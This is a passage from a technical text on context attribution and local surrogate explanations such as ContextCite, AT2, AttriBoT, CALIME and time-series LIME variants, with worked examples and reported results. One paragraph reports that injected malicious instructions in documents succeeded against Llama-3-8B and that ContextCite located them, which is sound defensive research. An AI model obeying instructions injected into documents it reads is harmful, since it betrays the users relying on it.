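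Context attribution is meant to find the passages that caused a model's statement, whereas asking the model to cite its sources is meant to find passages that support it. If the model misreads a sentence and states something false, nothing in the documents supports the statement, but an attribution method should still find the misread sentence. If the model answers from what it learned in training, no passage should get a high attribution score, even one that contains the answer.

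### From a prompt to a regression

ContextCite splits the documents into *d* sentences and deletes each independently with probability 1/2, leaving the question in the prompt. It then feeds the model its original answer, instead of having it write a new one, and records the probability of each token given the shortened prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. The product of these probabilities, p(v), is the probability that the model would have given the same answer under the mask v, which marks the sentences kept.

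The regression's target is the log-odds of the answer:

g(v) = log( p(v) / (1 − p(v)) )

A probability must lie between 0 and 1, so a linear fit can easily predict values outside that range, but log-odds can take any value. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, and 0.99 becomes 4.6. A long answer has a very small probability even with all the documents present, because p(v) is the product of many token probabilities. Its log-odds are then almost equal to log p(v), so a sentence that makes the answer ten times as likely adds about the same amount to the log-odds whatever the starting probability.

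The Lasso fits g(v) with an intercept and one attribution per sentence. To explain one statement within a longer answer, ContextCite uses only the probability of that statement's tokens, given the earlier part of the answer. ContextCite reuses the same runs of the model for every statement, so explaining a second one takes very little extra computation.

Unlike LIME, ContextCite weights all perturbations equally. A typical mask removes about half the sentences, so the surrogate describes how the model behaves on documents with large gaps as well as on documents close to the original. A separate coin flip decides whether to keep each sentence, so the regression's columns are correlated only by chance. ContextCite therefore meets the third independence assumption by design, but it still samples sentences independently and adds up their effects.

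### Ninety-eight sentences and 32 masks

In one example, Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from 2024, answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite used only 32 masks. Ordinary least squares has no unique solution with 32 rows and 99 unknowns, but the Lasso can cope if most of the weights are zero. Two sentences appeared to be mainly responsible for the answer. Under Wainwright's guide, finding two relevant features among 98 takes about

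2 × 2 × log(96) ≈ 18

samples, so 32 leaves some room. The same guide gives 27 samples for three relevant sentences and 36 for four, so 32 masks would soon be too few for an answer that draws on many parts of a text. The length of the text matters much less. The longest article in the experiments had 872 sentences, and finding two relevant ones among them would take about 27 samples.

With only 32 masks, some columns will be correlated by chance. The correlation between two coin-flip columns has a standard deviation of about 0.18, and the largest correlation between a relevant sentence and any of the 96 irrelevant ones is likely to be nearly 0.5. These chance correlations rarely mislead the Lasso when the two relevant weights have the same sign, because an irrelevant sentence's correlations with the two relevant sentences would have to add up to about 1.

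Cohen-Wang and colleagues also checked additivity in this example by plotting the surrogate's predictions against the model's actual log-odds for random masks. The points formed four clusters, one for each combination of keeping or removing the two important sentences. Removing both sentences lowered the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects.

"ContextCite: Attributing Model Generation to Context" argues that answers usually depend on few sentences. The paper tests this on news articles and Wikipedia pages by removing one sentence at a time and counting how many removals change the probability of a generated statement by a factor of two or more. The count was often small even for long texts. However, it misses sentences that state the same fact, since removing one changes little while the other remains. It may therefore understate how many sentences could have produced the answer.

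### Two measures and the first results

The first measure resembles the removal test on the security systems. If the method's *k* highest-scoring sentences are removed, the drop in log-probability is

log p(answer, all sentences kept) − log p(answer, top *k* removed)

If removing three sentences lowers the answer's probability from 0.8 to 0.1, its log-probability drops by log 8, or about 2.1. A larger drop means that the method found sentences that mattered more to the answer.

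The second measure, the linear datamodeling score, uses new random masks. For each mask, the analyst adds up the attributions of the sentences it keeps and treats the sum as a prediction. The score is Spearman's rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer, so it is 1 if both rank the masks in the same order.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, including TyDi QA (questions about whole Wikipedia articles), HotpotQA (questions that require information from more than one document) and CNN DailyMail (news articles to summarise). They used the models Llama-3-8B (2024), Phi-3-mini (2024) and Mistral-7B (2023), and ran a smaller test on Llama-3-70B (2024).

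On both measures, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or beat four alternatives: leave-one-out, average attention weights, gradient size, and the similarity in meaning between each sentence and the statement. Average attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so it can't be relied on for an untested model. ContextCite also found more influential sentences than KernelSHAP, especially with few masks.

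The two measures favor different methods. Leave-one-out finds the largest possible drop for *k* = 1 by definition, so ContextCite can at best equal it there. The rank correlation uses the same kind of random masks that ContextCite is fitted on, whereas leave-one-out is designed to measure the effect of removing one sentence from the full text. ContextCite's good scores still show that its surrogate predicts the effects of masks that were not used to fit it.

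ContextCite was also good at finding malicious instructions hidden in a document. On Llama-3-8B, 91 of 100 such attacks succeeded, and ContextCite ranked the injected text first in 90 of them. On Phi-3-mini, it did so for 90 per cent of 20 handwritten attacks. The effect of an injected instruction usually doesn't depend on the surrounding sentences, so an additive surrogate can model it easily.

### When either of two passages is enough

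Suppose two passages, A and B, can raise the log-odds of an answer by L. Either passage may be enough if both state the same fact, but the model may need both if each contains half of what the question asks for. The table gives the log-odds under the four masks, relative to the log-odds with neither passage, and the resulting attributions.

| | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kept | 0 | 0 |
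| Only A kept | L | 0 |
| Only B kept | L | 0 |
| Both kept | L | L |
| Weight in the linear fit | L/2 each | L/2 each |
| Intercept of the linear fit | L/4 | −L/4 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 each | L each |

If both passages are needed, the log-odds follow the same pattern as the earlier product model x₁x₂, and each passage gets a weight of L/2. If either is enough, the mean log-odds are L with A kept and L/2 with A removed, so A's weight is also L/2. A reader who sees only the attributions can't tell whether both passages were needed or either one would have been enough.

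Only the intercept differs. It is hard to use because in practice it also includes the log-odds of the answer with neither passage, which the analyst doesn't know without running the model with both removed.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest holding out a few masks to check the surrogate, for example with the rank correlation. That check would reveal little here. The correlation of 0.82 over these four masks looks reassuring in both cases, but the surrogate has entirely missed the relationship between the passages.

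Leave-one-out distinguishes redundant passages from passages that are both needed, but its scores don't add up to the passages' joint effect. If two passages together raise the log-odds by L, each scores zero when they are redundant and L when both are needed, for a total of 0 or 2L. Combining leave-one-out with the surrogate works better. If the surrogate gives passages A and B similar weights, the analyst can run the model once more with only A removed. If the log-odds barely change, B can stand in for A.

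The problem gets worse with more copies. If any one of *m* passages is enough, the linear fit gives each of them a weight of

L / 2^(*m* − 1)

because the answer changes only when the mask removes all of them. Five copies get L/16 each and ten get L/512, which the Lasso would probably set to zero. The explanation then contains no sources, just as it would if the model had answered from its training. Running the model once with all the documents removed would distinguish these explanations, since only an answer from training would remain likely.

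Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linearity to fail when information is repeated. Such repetition is common in ordinary documents. In one news article they use, about the arrest of a gambling company's director, a photo caption repeats most of the opening sentence. Documents that a search tool retrieves for the same question are also likely to overlap.

Many questions need two facts. One HotpotQA question asks which artist has worked with King Crimson and released a solo album in 2011. The answer combines a sentence about the artist's collaborations with one about his album. ContextCite's four highest attributions for Llama-3-8B's answer were 1.82, 1.79, 1.71 and 1.46. Such similar numbers could come from sentences that repeat each other, that the model needs together, or that each contribute separately.

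### Passages that refer to one another

Removing a sentence can also change what another sentence means. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie.

Suppose the question is who visits San Francisco, the model answers "Charlie", and the sentence about John always stays. Let the log-odds of "Charlie" rise by L when both other sentences are present. If only the last sentence is present, the text points to John, so let the log-odds fall by L. Without the last sentence, they stay at 0. The linear fit then gives the following weights:

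- "Charlie lives in New York": L/2 − (−L/2) = L
- "He sometimes visits San Francisco": 0 − 0 = 0

The only sentence that mentions San Francisco gets no credit. The same cancellation made "good" look irrelevant in "not good".

The shortened text is fluent, unlike the word fragments that LIME creates, so a test for unnatural text would not flag it. But the model is now answering from documents with a different meaning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reduce the problem slightly for HotpotQA by keeping a document's title whenever at least one of its sentences remains. The model can use the title to work out who "he" is, but it can't resolve every reference this way.

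Dependence between words is usually stronger than dependence between sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with single words as features on a dataset of questions that require counting and arithmetic. It still matched or beat the alternatives, but its rank correlation was lower than with sentences. They suggest that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words interact too strongly for a linear surrogate to capture, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

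Statements in the answer can also depend on one another. Suppose the model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." ContextCite keeps the first statement in place when it explains the second. The model can infer the age from the first statement, so removing the source of the birth date may have no effect on the second. ContextCite then attributes the age to no passage, although it comes indirectly from the documents.

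### Judging a set of sentences together

One way to avoid adding up separate effects is to test a whole set of sentences at once. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use this idea to improve the citations that a language model writes. For a statement and a set of cited sentences E, they calculate two numbers:

drop = log p(statement, all sentences) − log p(statement, all except E)

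hold = log p(statement, only E) − log p(statement, all sentences)

A large drop means the cited sentences are necessary, and a hold close to zero or above means they are sufficient. SelfCite adds the drop and the hold to get a reward.

For passages A and B above, the separate drop and hold values show whether either passage is enough or both are needed, which the linear weights don't show. Suppose L is a change in log-probability and the citation contains only A. If either passage is enough, the drop and the hold are both 0. If both passages are needed, the drop is L and the hold is −L. The reward is the sum of the two values, which is 0 in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish the cases. Citing both passages gives a reward of L in either case. SelfCite therefore favors citing both passages even when one would be enough to support the statement.

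The reward also doesn't penalise irrelevant sentences in a citation that already contains the important ones. Chuang and colleagues discourage such additions by rejecting citations longer than 384 tokens, unless they are a single sentence.

SelfCite started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) that other researchers had already trained to cite. For each statement, it sampled ten possible citations and kept the one with the highest reward. It also used the improved citations as training examples. GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences supported the statements on five tasks with long documents. The score is the F1 averaged over these tasks.

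| Method | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B asked to cite | 19.7 |
| ContextCite, 32 masks | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 masks | 68.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B trained to cite | 73.8 |
| The same model with SelfCite training and sampling | 79.1 |

ContextCite does much better here than asking the untrained model for citations, even though it was not designed to find supporting text. Its gain from 256 masks suggests that 32 were too few for some of these documents. On HotpotQA, its F1 was 43.9 with 32 masks and 49.2 with 256. Most of the other models in the comparison also did worse on HotpotQA than on single documents, so ContextCite's lower score there may not be due to its additive surrogate, which might be expected to struggle with questions that need several passages. The score measures support, so ContextCite would be penalized for correctly identifying a passage that the model had misread.

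### Predicting the effect of removal from attention

ContextCite runs the model at least 32 times for each new answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, replace those runs with a calculation from the model's attention weights. Their method, AT2, gives a sentence *s* the attribution

Σₕ θₕ × aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the total attention that head *h* gives to the sentence, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The coefficient θₕ says how useful that head is for attribution. In one of their examples, a head attended to the distances of the field goals that the answer mentioned, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated words. Averaging all the heads would mix these signals.

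AT2 learns the coefficients from random masks, but only once per model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used 2,000 training examples with 32 masks each, or about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, explaining a new answer takes less than half the time of one run. AT2 hides a removed passage from the model's attention instead of deleting it, so later words keep their positions. But "he" would still lose its connection with Charlie, because the model can't attend to the hidden sentence.

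AT2 makes the same additive assumption as ContextCite. It predicts the effect of a mask by adding up the attributions of the passages that remain, and fits θ so that these sums agree with the model's outputs. Redundant passages therefore cause the same difficulty, regardless of which attention heads the method relies on.

The tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, both from 2024, answering from documents. AT2 performed about as well as separate surrogates fitted with many masks per answer, and better than gradients or average attention. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked nearly as well as those learned from the task itself. This is good evidence that, at least in these two models, attention heads that are useful for one task are also useful for others.

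Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a 2025 model that writes out intermediate reasoning before its answer, and attributed the answer to sentences in that reasoning. AT2 again did about as well as the separate surrogates. But later reasoning steps often repeat earlier results. If a late sentence repeats a number calculated earlier, removing the calculation may hardly affect the answer, so a measure based on removal would give the calculation a low score even though the number came from it.

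### Making leave-one-out affordable

Leave-one-out requires running the model once for every sentence, which takes a lot of computation when the model is large and the prompt is long. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) combines several ways of reducing this computation.

- A transformer processes text from left to right, so removing a sentence doesn't change the calculations for the text before it. AttriBoT stores and reuses them, which saves about half the arithmetic.
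- It can remove whole paragraphs first, keep the ones with the largest effects, and test only the sentences in those.
- A smaller model from the same family can estimate how the large model's probabilities would change.

The paragraph step assumes a kind of additivity, in which removing a paragraph has about the same effect as the sum of the effects of removing its sentences one by one. For Llama-3.1-70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. This strongly supports the shortcut for that dataset, but HotpotQA questions combine facts from different passages, so most of the important interactions are probably between paragraphs. If two paragraphs repeat the same fact, removing either one alone has almost no effect, and AttriBoT may discard both before scoring any sentences.

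A smaller model can stand in for a larger one only if both respond similarly to missing passages. The correlation with Llama-3.1-70B's leave-one-out scores was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen 2.5 72B with smaller Qwen models. Small models from a different family than the large model were somewhat less reliable.

The combined method was more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. It also needed far less compute than ContextCite to reach the same agreement with the large model's leave-one-out scores. Because that comparison treats leave-one-out as the correct answer, it shows that AttriBoT approximates leave-one-out efficiently, but not that leave-one-out is the better explanation. For example, when either of two passages is enough, ContextCite would score worse for giving them L/2 each, although a user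 might well want to see both.

### A guarantee for leave-one-out

None of these shortcuts comes with a proof of accuracy. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) provides one that holds if the effects of interactions shrink quickly enough.

They let the analyst remove a passage gradually. Passage *i* has a number wᵢ, which is 0 when the passage is fully present and 1 when it is absent, and the model's attention to the passage fades in between. Near the full prompt, they write the log-probability of the answer as

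φ(w) = φ(0) + Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ + Σᵢⱼ bᵢⱼ wᵢ wⱼ + …

The aᵢ describe passages separately, the bᵢⱼ describe pairs and the curvature of single effects, and later terms involve higher powers and larger groups. The function is stable if, for every degree *r* and every B > 0, the coefficients of that degree satisfy

√( sum of their squares ) ≤ α(B) / B^r

where α(B) doesn't depend on *r*. The main guarantee needs α(4) to be finite, so the bound on the coefficients falls by a factor of four with each degree. Interactions are allowed, but their total size at high degrees must be small.

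One backward pass through the network gives all the aᵢ exactly. The algorithm estimates the remaining terms from derivatives in random directions and calculates the leave-one-out scores with the largest estimated errors exactly. With high probability, every estimate is then within ε × α(4) of the true value after a number of model calls proportional to

√( log(1/ε) ) / ε

or after *n* calls if that is fewer, where *n* is the number of passages. The expression equals about 15 for ε = 0.1 and 215 for ε = 0.01, before multiplication by a constant. It doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access can do better by more than a constant factor.

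These calls are more demanding than ContextCite's. They return gradients and higher derivatives as well as a probability, so the method needs the model's internals. It also shares the limits of leave-one-out. When either of A and B is enough, the log-probability can be

φ(w) = L (1 − w_A w_B)

apart from a constant. This function satisfies the stability condition easily, and the algorithm would correctly estimate both leave-one-out scores as zero. The guarantee ensures that the numbers are accurate, but a reader would still see two irrelevant passages.

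The only experiment used Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from 2024, and a prompt with twelve short news items. The seventh item contained the answer, that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. Liaw and colleagues evaluated that item exactly, kept it in the prompt, and applied the method to the other eleven. The estimated size of the coefficients fell as their degree rose, over the four degrees measured, as stability requires. But those eleven items were irrelevant to the question, so the test shows little about whether stability would hold when the model combines several passages. Liaw and colleagues describe the experiments as minimal and note that calculating all twelve scores directly might be faster.

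### Measuring the interactions themselves

The two cases in the redundancy example look quite different once the surrogate includes a product. With z equal to 1 for a passage that is kept, they are

- either is enough: L z_A + L z_B − L z_A z_B
- both are needed: L z_A z_B

The negative product means the passages can replace each other, and the positive one means they work together. As with pairs of words in LIME, the obstacle is the number of possible products. The Antarctica text has 4,753 pairs of sentences and 152,096 groups of three.

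SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, deal with this by replacing the assumption of additivity with the assumption that only a few of the possible interactions matter. SPEX looks for these interactions with a sparse Fourier transform, which recovers a function with few important components from relatively few masks. ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs and then extracts interactions from the trees. The coefficients in the formulas above are called Möbius coefficients, and Liaw and colleagues cite an earlier guarantee by Kang and colleagues that they can be recovered when the interactions are few and randomly located.

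The number of interactions depends partly on whether the analyst writes the formula in terms of kept or removed passages. If any one of ten passages is enough for an answer, the formula in terms of kept passages has 1,023 nonzero coefficients, one for every possible group of passages. In terms of removed passages it has a single product, because the answer changes only when all ten are gone. If all ten passages are needed, the reverse holds, and the formula in terms of kept passages is the one with a single product.

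## Sampling neighbours that respect correlation and order

Methods that measure interactions between passages relax the additivity assumption, but they still remove each passage without regard to the others. Other methods perturb correlated features together or preserve the order of a sequence. This can make the perturbed inputs more realistic, but it often makes the features' effects harder to separate.

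### A radar scheduler with correlated inputs

*Explainable AI for Radar Resource Management* explains a neural network that divides a radar's time. In each 2.5-second cycle, the radar tracks up to five targets and scans for new ones in the remaining time. The network learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulation and adjusts towards those that earn a higher reward. It receives 16 numbers: two coordinates and a tracking cost for each target, and a penalty for exceeding the time budget. It outputs five tracking times.

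The tracking cost measures the uncertainty in the radar's estimate of a target's position. It rises with distance because distant targets are harder to measure. LIME adds independent noise to every input, so it can create a sample in which a nearby target has the tracking cost of a distant one.

The paper's method, DL-LIME, adds noise only to the ten coordinates and the price. A second neural network, trained on states the scheduler encountered in simulation, then predicts the five costs from those 11 values. The remaining steps are the same as in LIME, with 10,000 perturbations and a ridge regression on all 16 inputs.

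| | Scheduler | LIME | DL-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in tracking times | – | 2.27 | 1.95 |
| Average utility | 43,900 | 40,100 | 44,900 |
| Share of cycles with the highest utility | 48.6% | 11.2% | 40.2% |
| Seconds per explanation | – | 0.42 | 1.70 |

DL-LIME's error is 14 per cent lower than LIME's. Like the first LEMNA test, this compares the surrogate with the network only at the input being explained. The paper gives no unit for the error, but it is very unlikely to be seconds. Tracking times lie between 0 and 2.5 seconds, so a constant guess of 1.25 seconds would be wrong by at most 1.25 seconds. If the errors were in seconds, both surrogates would do worse than this constant guess.

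To measure utility, the researchers let each surrogate run the radar in place of the scheduler. Utility rises with better scanning and falls with higher tracking costs. DL-LIME scored higher than the scheduler, but a perfect copy would have matched the scheduler's score, so the higher score is not evidence of fidelity. The measure also leaves out the penalty for exceeding the time budget, so a surrogate might gain utility by giving tracking more time than the budget allows.

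The neighbourhood is also very wide. The noise added to each input has the same variance as the input itself across the whole simulation. The kernel width is 2.5, but the inputs are divided by ten million, so a target 20 kilometres away has coordinates of at most 0.002. Unless the software rescales the inputs first, nearly all perturbations have a sample weight close to 1.

DL-LIME's explanations usually ranked a target's previous tracking cost as the most important input for its next tracking time, but they can't establish that the scheduler relies on these costs. A scheduler could ignore them and calculate each target's distance from its coordinates. A linear surrogate can't compute the squares and square root this requires, but tracking cost rises with distance in DL-LIME's samples, so the regression would give weight to costs that the scheduler doesn't use. If the noise were independent,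 those weights would be close to zero.

### Touching patches and causal graphs

*A Modified Perturbed Sampling Method for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation* (Shi, Zhang and Fan, 2020) changes LIME's sampler for images, where neighbouring patches often belong to the same object. The method, MPS-LIME, lists every patch on its own, every pair of touching patches and every set of three patches that all touch each other. Each perturbation shows one of these sets and hides the rest of the image.

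The method was tested on six photographs with Google's Inception network. Its surrogate's R² was between 0.89 and 0.99, compared with 0.35 to 0.74 for LIME, and it took about half as long. But each surrogate was scored on its own perturbations, and when at most three patches are visible, there are fewer interactions that a linear model can't capture. Three patches on a blank background also look less like a photograph than LIME's images, which show about half the patches.

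MPS-LIME keeps the regression well-conditioned because its columns are only weakly correlated. If an image has 50 patches and each touches six others, there are about 300 groups, and the columns for two touching patches have a correlation of about 0.2. The perturbations take into account which patches are adjacent, but they are not realistic.

*Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations* (Cinquini and Guidotti, 2022) presents CALIME, a method for tables that draws samples from a causal graph, a graph showing which columns influence others.

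1. It infers the graph from a dataset.
2. It learns a distribution for each column that has no causes in the graph, and a regression that predicts each remaining column from its causes.
3. To create a row, it draws new values for some of the columns without causes, then recalculates every column that depends on them.
4. It weights the rows and fits a Lasso, as LIME does.

The CALIME paper uses the example of a loan application in which age influences education. LIME may generate a 24-year-old applicant with a doctorate, whereas CALIME changes education only when age changes.

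On a dataset of red wines, the average distance from an artificial row to the nearest real one fell from 0.234 with LIME to 0.092 with CALIME, and the surrogate's R² rose from 0.489 to 0.683. On banknotes, R² hardly changed, from 0.657 to 0.661. CALIME took about ten times as long as LIME and works only with continuous columns.

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, tested CALIME independently. Their breast cancer data suit the method well because all 30 columns are continuous. Several columns, such as the radius and perimeter of cell nuclei, are nearly copies of each other. The table shows results averaged over three neural networks. Overlap is the Jaccard index between the top five features for a patient and those for a slightly altered copy of that patient.

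| | LIME | CALIME |
|---|---|---|
| R² | 0.375 | 0.893 |
| Overlap of top five features | 0.928 | 0.285 |

CALIME's surrogate predicts the networks' outputs much better, but the two lists share only about two features out of five (an overlap of 0.285). Correlated columns would produce this combination, because many different sets of weights then predict almost equally well. Khadka and colleagues did not test that explanation. CALIME was also less stable than LIME on average across their six datasets, though most of those include categorical columns, which it was not designed to handle.

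### Pairs of points across the decision boundary

Khadka and colleagues' own method, ABLE, chooses samples by their position relative to the decision boundary. It adds a little random noise to the input to create 150 nearby points. For each point, an adversarial attack searches for a very small change that makes the network predict another class. A second attack starts from the altered point and restores the original class. The two resulting points lie close to the boundary on opposite sides, and ABLE fits a logistic regression to all 150 pairs.

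The best version of ABLE had an average R² of 0.906 across six datasets and three networks, compared with 0.502 for LIME. The comparison favours ABLE because each method was scored in its own neighbourhood. Each column is scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and ABLE's noise has a total length of at most 0.2, so in a table with 30 columns a typical value moves by about 0.04 standard deviations. Most smooth networks are nearly linear over such a small distance.

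ABLE doesn't preserve correlations. If two columns have a correlation of 0.9 and the network uses only the first, an attack that follows the network's gradient changes only the first. The resulting row may be unlike any real one, but the change correctly shows which column the network uses. In the debate over how explanations should handle correlated inputs, ABLE is therefore closer to being true to the model than to the data.

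### Altering whole segments of a time series

In a time series, such as hourly temperatures, each reading usually resembles the one before it. Adding independent noise to each reading breaks this pattern. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) gives the example of noise that inverts a yield curve, putting short-term interest rates above long-term ones, even though the earlier data make this impossible.

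Versions of LIME for time series therefore treat a segment of consecutive readings as one feature. An early version, LEFTIST, used segments of equal length, according to *Using a Local Surrogate Model to Interpret Temporal Shifts* (2024). These fixed boundaries may split a meaningful pattern.

*TS-MULE* (Schlegel, Vo and colleagues, 2021) compares segments of equal length with five alternatives. One, based on the SAX method, replaces each reading with a letter for its range of values and starts a new segment whenever the letter changes, so the sequence aaabbaccc is split into aaa, bb, a and ccc. Another measures the distance between each stretch of the series and its closest match elsewhere in the series, and starts a new segment where that distance changes sharply.

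Schlegel and colleagues scored each method by replacing the highest-ranked readings with zeros and comparing the change in the model's error with the change from replacing random readings. A score above 1 is better than random. For a recurrent network that forecasts road traffic from 72 readings, cutting the series at sharp changes in the matching distance scored 9.29, while using segments that grow exponentially in length scored 0.62. For air quality, with only 24 readings per forecast, equal segments worked well. The choice of segments can therefore matter a great deal, though they call these results preliminary.

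Their reported results use only zeros as replacements, but other values can give very different explanations. Suppose a segment contains temperatures of 20 and 24 degrees, the readings on either side are 16 and 28, and the whole series has a mean of 15. The table gives the segment's weight for two models, one that averages the segment's two readings and another that subtracts the first from the second.

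| Replacement | Average of the readings | Second minus first |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 22 | 4 |
| Mean of the series | 7 | 4 |
| Straight line between neighbours | 0 | 0 |

Zero is a real temperature here, so the first row compares the segment with freezing weather. The second row compares it with a typical day. Interpolation restores exactly the values that the mask removed, so the segment appears irrelevant to both models, although it is the only part of the series they use. Interpolation produces the most natural series, but it measures only what the segment adds to the information in its neighbours.

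*Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models* (2023) lists further options, including segments copied from other series or produced by a generative model. It also describes measuring closeness by dynamic time warping, which allows for shifts in time, so two heartbeats of the same shape count as close even if one starts slightly later.

*LIMESegment* (Sivill and Flach, 2022) addresses segmentation, realistic replacement and closeness together. Lecture slides from the University of Würzburg explain that the method first looks for homogeneous segments, a task known as change-point detection. Sivill and Flach report better results than earlier versions of LIME on various classification tasks. However, LIMESegment handles only one variable at a time, so it can't preserve correlations between variables recorded together, such as temperature and humidity.

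Other work uses realistic replacements without fitting a linear surrogate. *Explaining time series classifiers through meaningful perturbation and optimisation* trains a generative model to replace parts of a series with plausible values, then searches for the smallest set of features critical to the prediction. The sets it finds are smaller than those from existing methods.

### Filling the gaps left by removed words

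A language model can fill the gaps in a text in much the same way. When the analyst removes "bad" from "The movie was bad", the model predicts a likely last word, and the classifier receives the completed sentence instead of "The movie was". The completed sentence is fluent, but the new word may be "terrible", in which case the mask records "bad" as absent even though the sentence means the same.

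The new words also depend on the words that remain. Suppose a review calls a film "dull" and "tedious", and a classifier adds 1 for each positive word and subtracts 1 for each negative one. Suppose also that when one of the two words is missing, the language model fills the gap with a negative word 90 per cent of the time, and that when both are missing, positive and negative words are equally likely.

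| Words kept | Score after deletion | Average score after filling |
|---|---|---|
| Both | −2 | −2 |
| One | −1 | −1.8 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With deletion, an additive surrogate fits exactly and gives each word a weight of −1. With filling, equal sample weights still give each word −1, but the surrogate is off by 0.4 on every mask. Removing one word changes the average score by only 0.2, so a narrow kernel would make both words look almost irrelevant. The classifier is additive, so the interaction comes entirely from the language model. Filling can therefore produce fewer off-distribution inputs but make additivity a worse assumption.

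### Keeping the sampler and changing the surrogate

NDT-LIME, introduced in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026), keeps LIME's sampler but replaces the linear surrogate with a neural decision tree. It first fits an ordinary decision tree to the perturbations, then converts the tree into a small neural network in which each yes-or-no split becomes a gradual transition. It then adjusts the splits and leaf values to match the original model more closely.

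The method was tested on eight tabular datasets by explaining a network with four hidden layers. The table gives R² on the perturbed samples for three of these datasets.

| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Decision tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.527 | 0.686 | 0.785 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

On California Housing, the linear surrogate was the main problem. None of the ten other LIME variants in the comparison scored above 0.502, and several of them change only the sampling. On Ames Housing, which has 80 columns, the plain linear surrogate did better than either tree. A more flexible surrogate has more to learn from the same perturbations. It may also score well partly by fitting the perturbations that trained it, because the paper's definition of fidelity doesn't require new ones.

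Explanations also varied more between runs on some datasets. On images of handwritten digits, the average similarity between repeated explanations was 0.816, down from 0.980 with the linear surrogate.

A tree can represent interactions that a linear surrogate misses, such as an output of 1 only when two features are both present. The reader sees that interaction only if the explanation includes the tree's rules. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos compare explanations as lists of one number per feature, which do not show it. The perturbations are also still independent, so a more accurate surrogate may only be a better description of the model's arbitrary behaviour on unrealistic rows.

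### What a correlation of 0.9 costs

In an ordinary least-squares fit, the variance of a weight is approximately

Var(wⱼ) = s² / ( n × Var(xⱼ) × (1 − Rⱼ²) )

Here s² is the variance of the surrogate's errors, *n* is the number of perturbations, and 1 / (1 − Rⱼ²) is the variance inflation factor from the superconductor example. With independent sampling, the factor is close to 1. If the samples preserve a correlation of 0.9 between two features, Rⱼ² is 0.9² = 0.81, and the factor is

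1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

The analyst therefore needs about 5.3 times as many queries for the same precision, or about 26,000 instead of LIME's usual 5,000. The number of queries needed rises steeply as the correlation approaches 1.

| Correlation | Variance multiplied by | Queries to match 5,000 independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 6,700 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 26,300 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 51,300 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 251,300 |

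These figures hold only if s² stays the same. It may fall if the model behaves more simply on realistic inputs, which would offset part of the effect of correlation. On the wine data, CALIME reduced the share of variance that the surrogate failed to explain from 0.511 to 0.317, a factor of 1.6, which would not be enough to offset a correlation of 0.9.

More queries reduce only random error. Suppose a model uses only one of two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, and a linear surrogate accounts for half the variance in the output. With 32 queries, a Lasso would select the wrong feature first about one time in ten, and with 5,000 it would almost never do so. But if the model is non-linear in its inputs, a column it never uses can fit the output better than those it does use, however many queries the analyst makes. The imaginary radar scheduler that ignores tracking costs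 is an example.

The increase in variance applies when the regression's columns hold the features' values, as in DL-LIME and CALIME. If the analyst instead draws independent masks and a generator fills the gaps, the mask columns remain uncorrelated, but the weights become harder to interpret. If a model uses only x₁ and the mask removes x₁ but keeps x₂, the generator partly restores x₁ from x₂, so x₂ gets credit. An unused column had a Shapley value of 0.45 in the earlier example for the same reason.

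If features are sampled independently, the regression can separate their effects, but some of the inputs it is fitted to would never occur. Realistic sampling avoids those inputs, but the weights then either become imprecise or split credit between related features.

### Grouping correlated features

The individual weights of correlated features are imprecise, but their sum isn't. For two features with variance 1 and correlation *r*, the formulas are

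Var(w₁ + w₂) = 2s² / ( n (1 + r) )
Var(w₁ − w₂) = 2s² / ( n (1 − r) )

When two features are sampled with a correlation of 0.9 instead of independently, the variance of the difference between their estimated coefficients is ten times as large, but the variance of the sum falls by almost half. The data are therefore much better evidence of the features' combined effect than of each one's separate effect. An analyst can treat the two as one feature, replace both values with a pair from the same real row, and report a single attribution.

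Groups of this kind include a segment of a time series, the words in a sentence, and an occupation that the sampler redraws as a whole. LEMNA's fused lasso groups the weights but not the perturbations.

The group's attribution doesn't show which members matter. In the earlier example where x₁ and x₂ were always equal, the models x₁, x₂ and 6x₁ − 5x₂ would all give the group the same attribution, so an auditor couldn't tell from it which columns a model uses.

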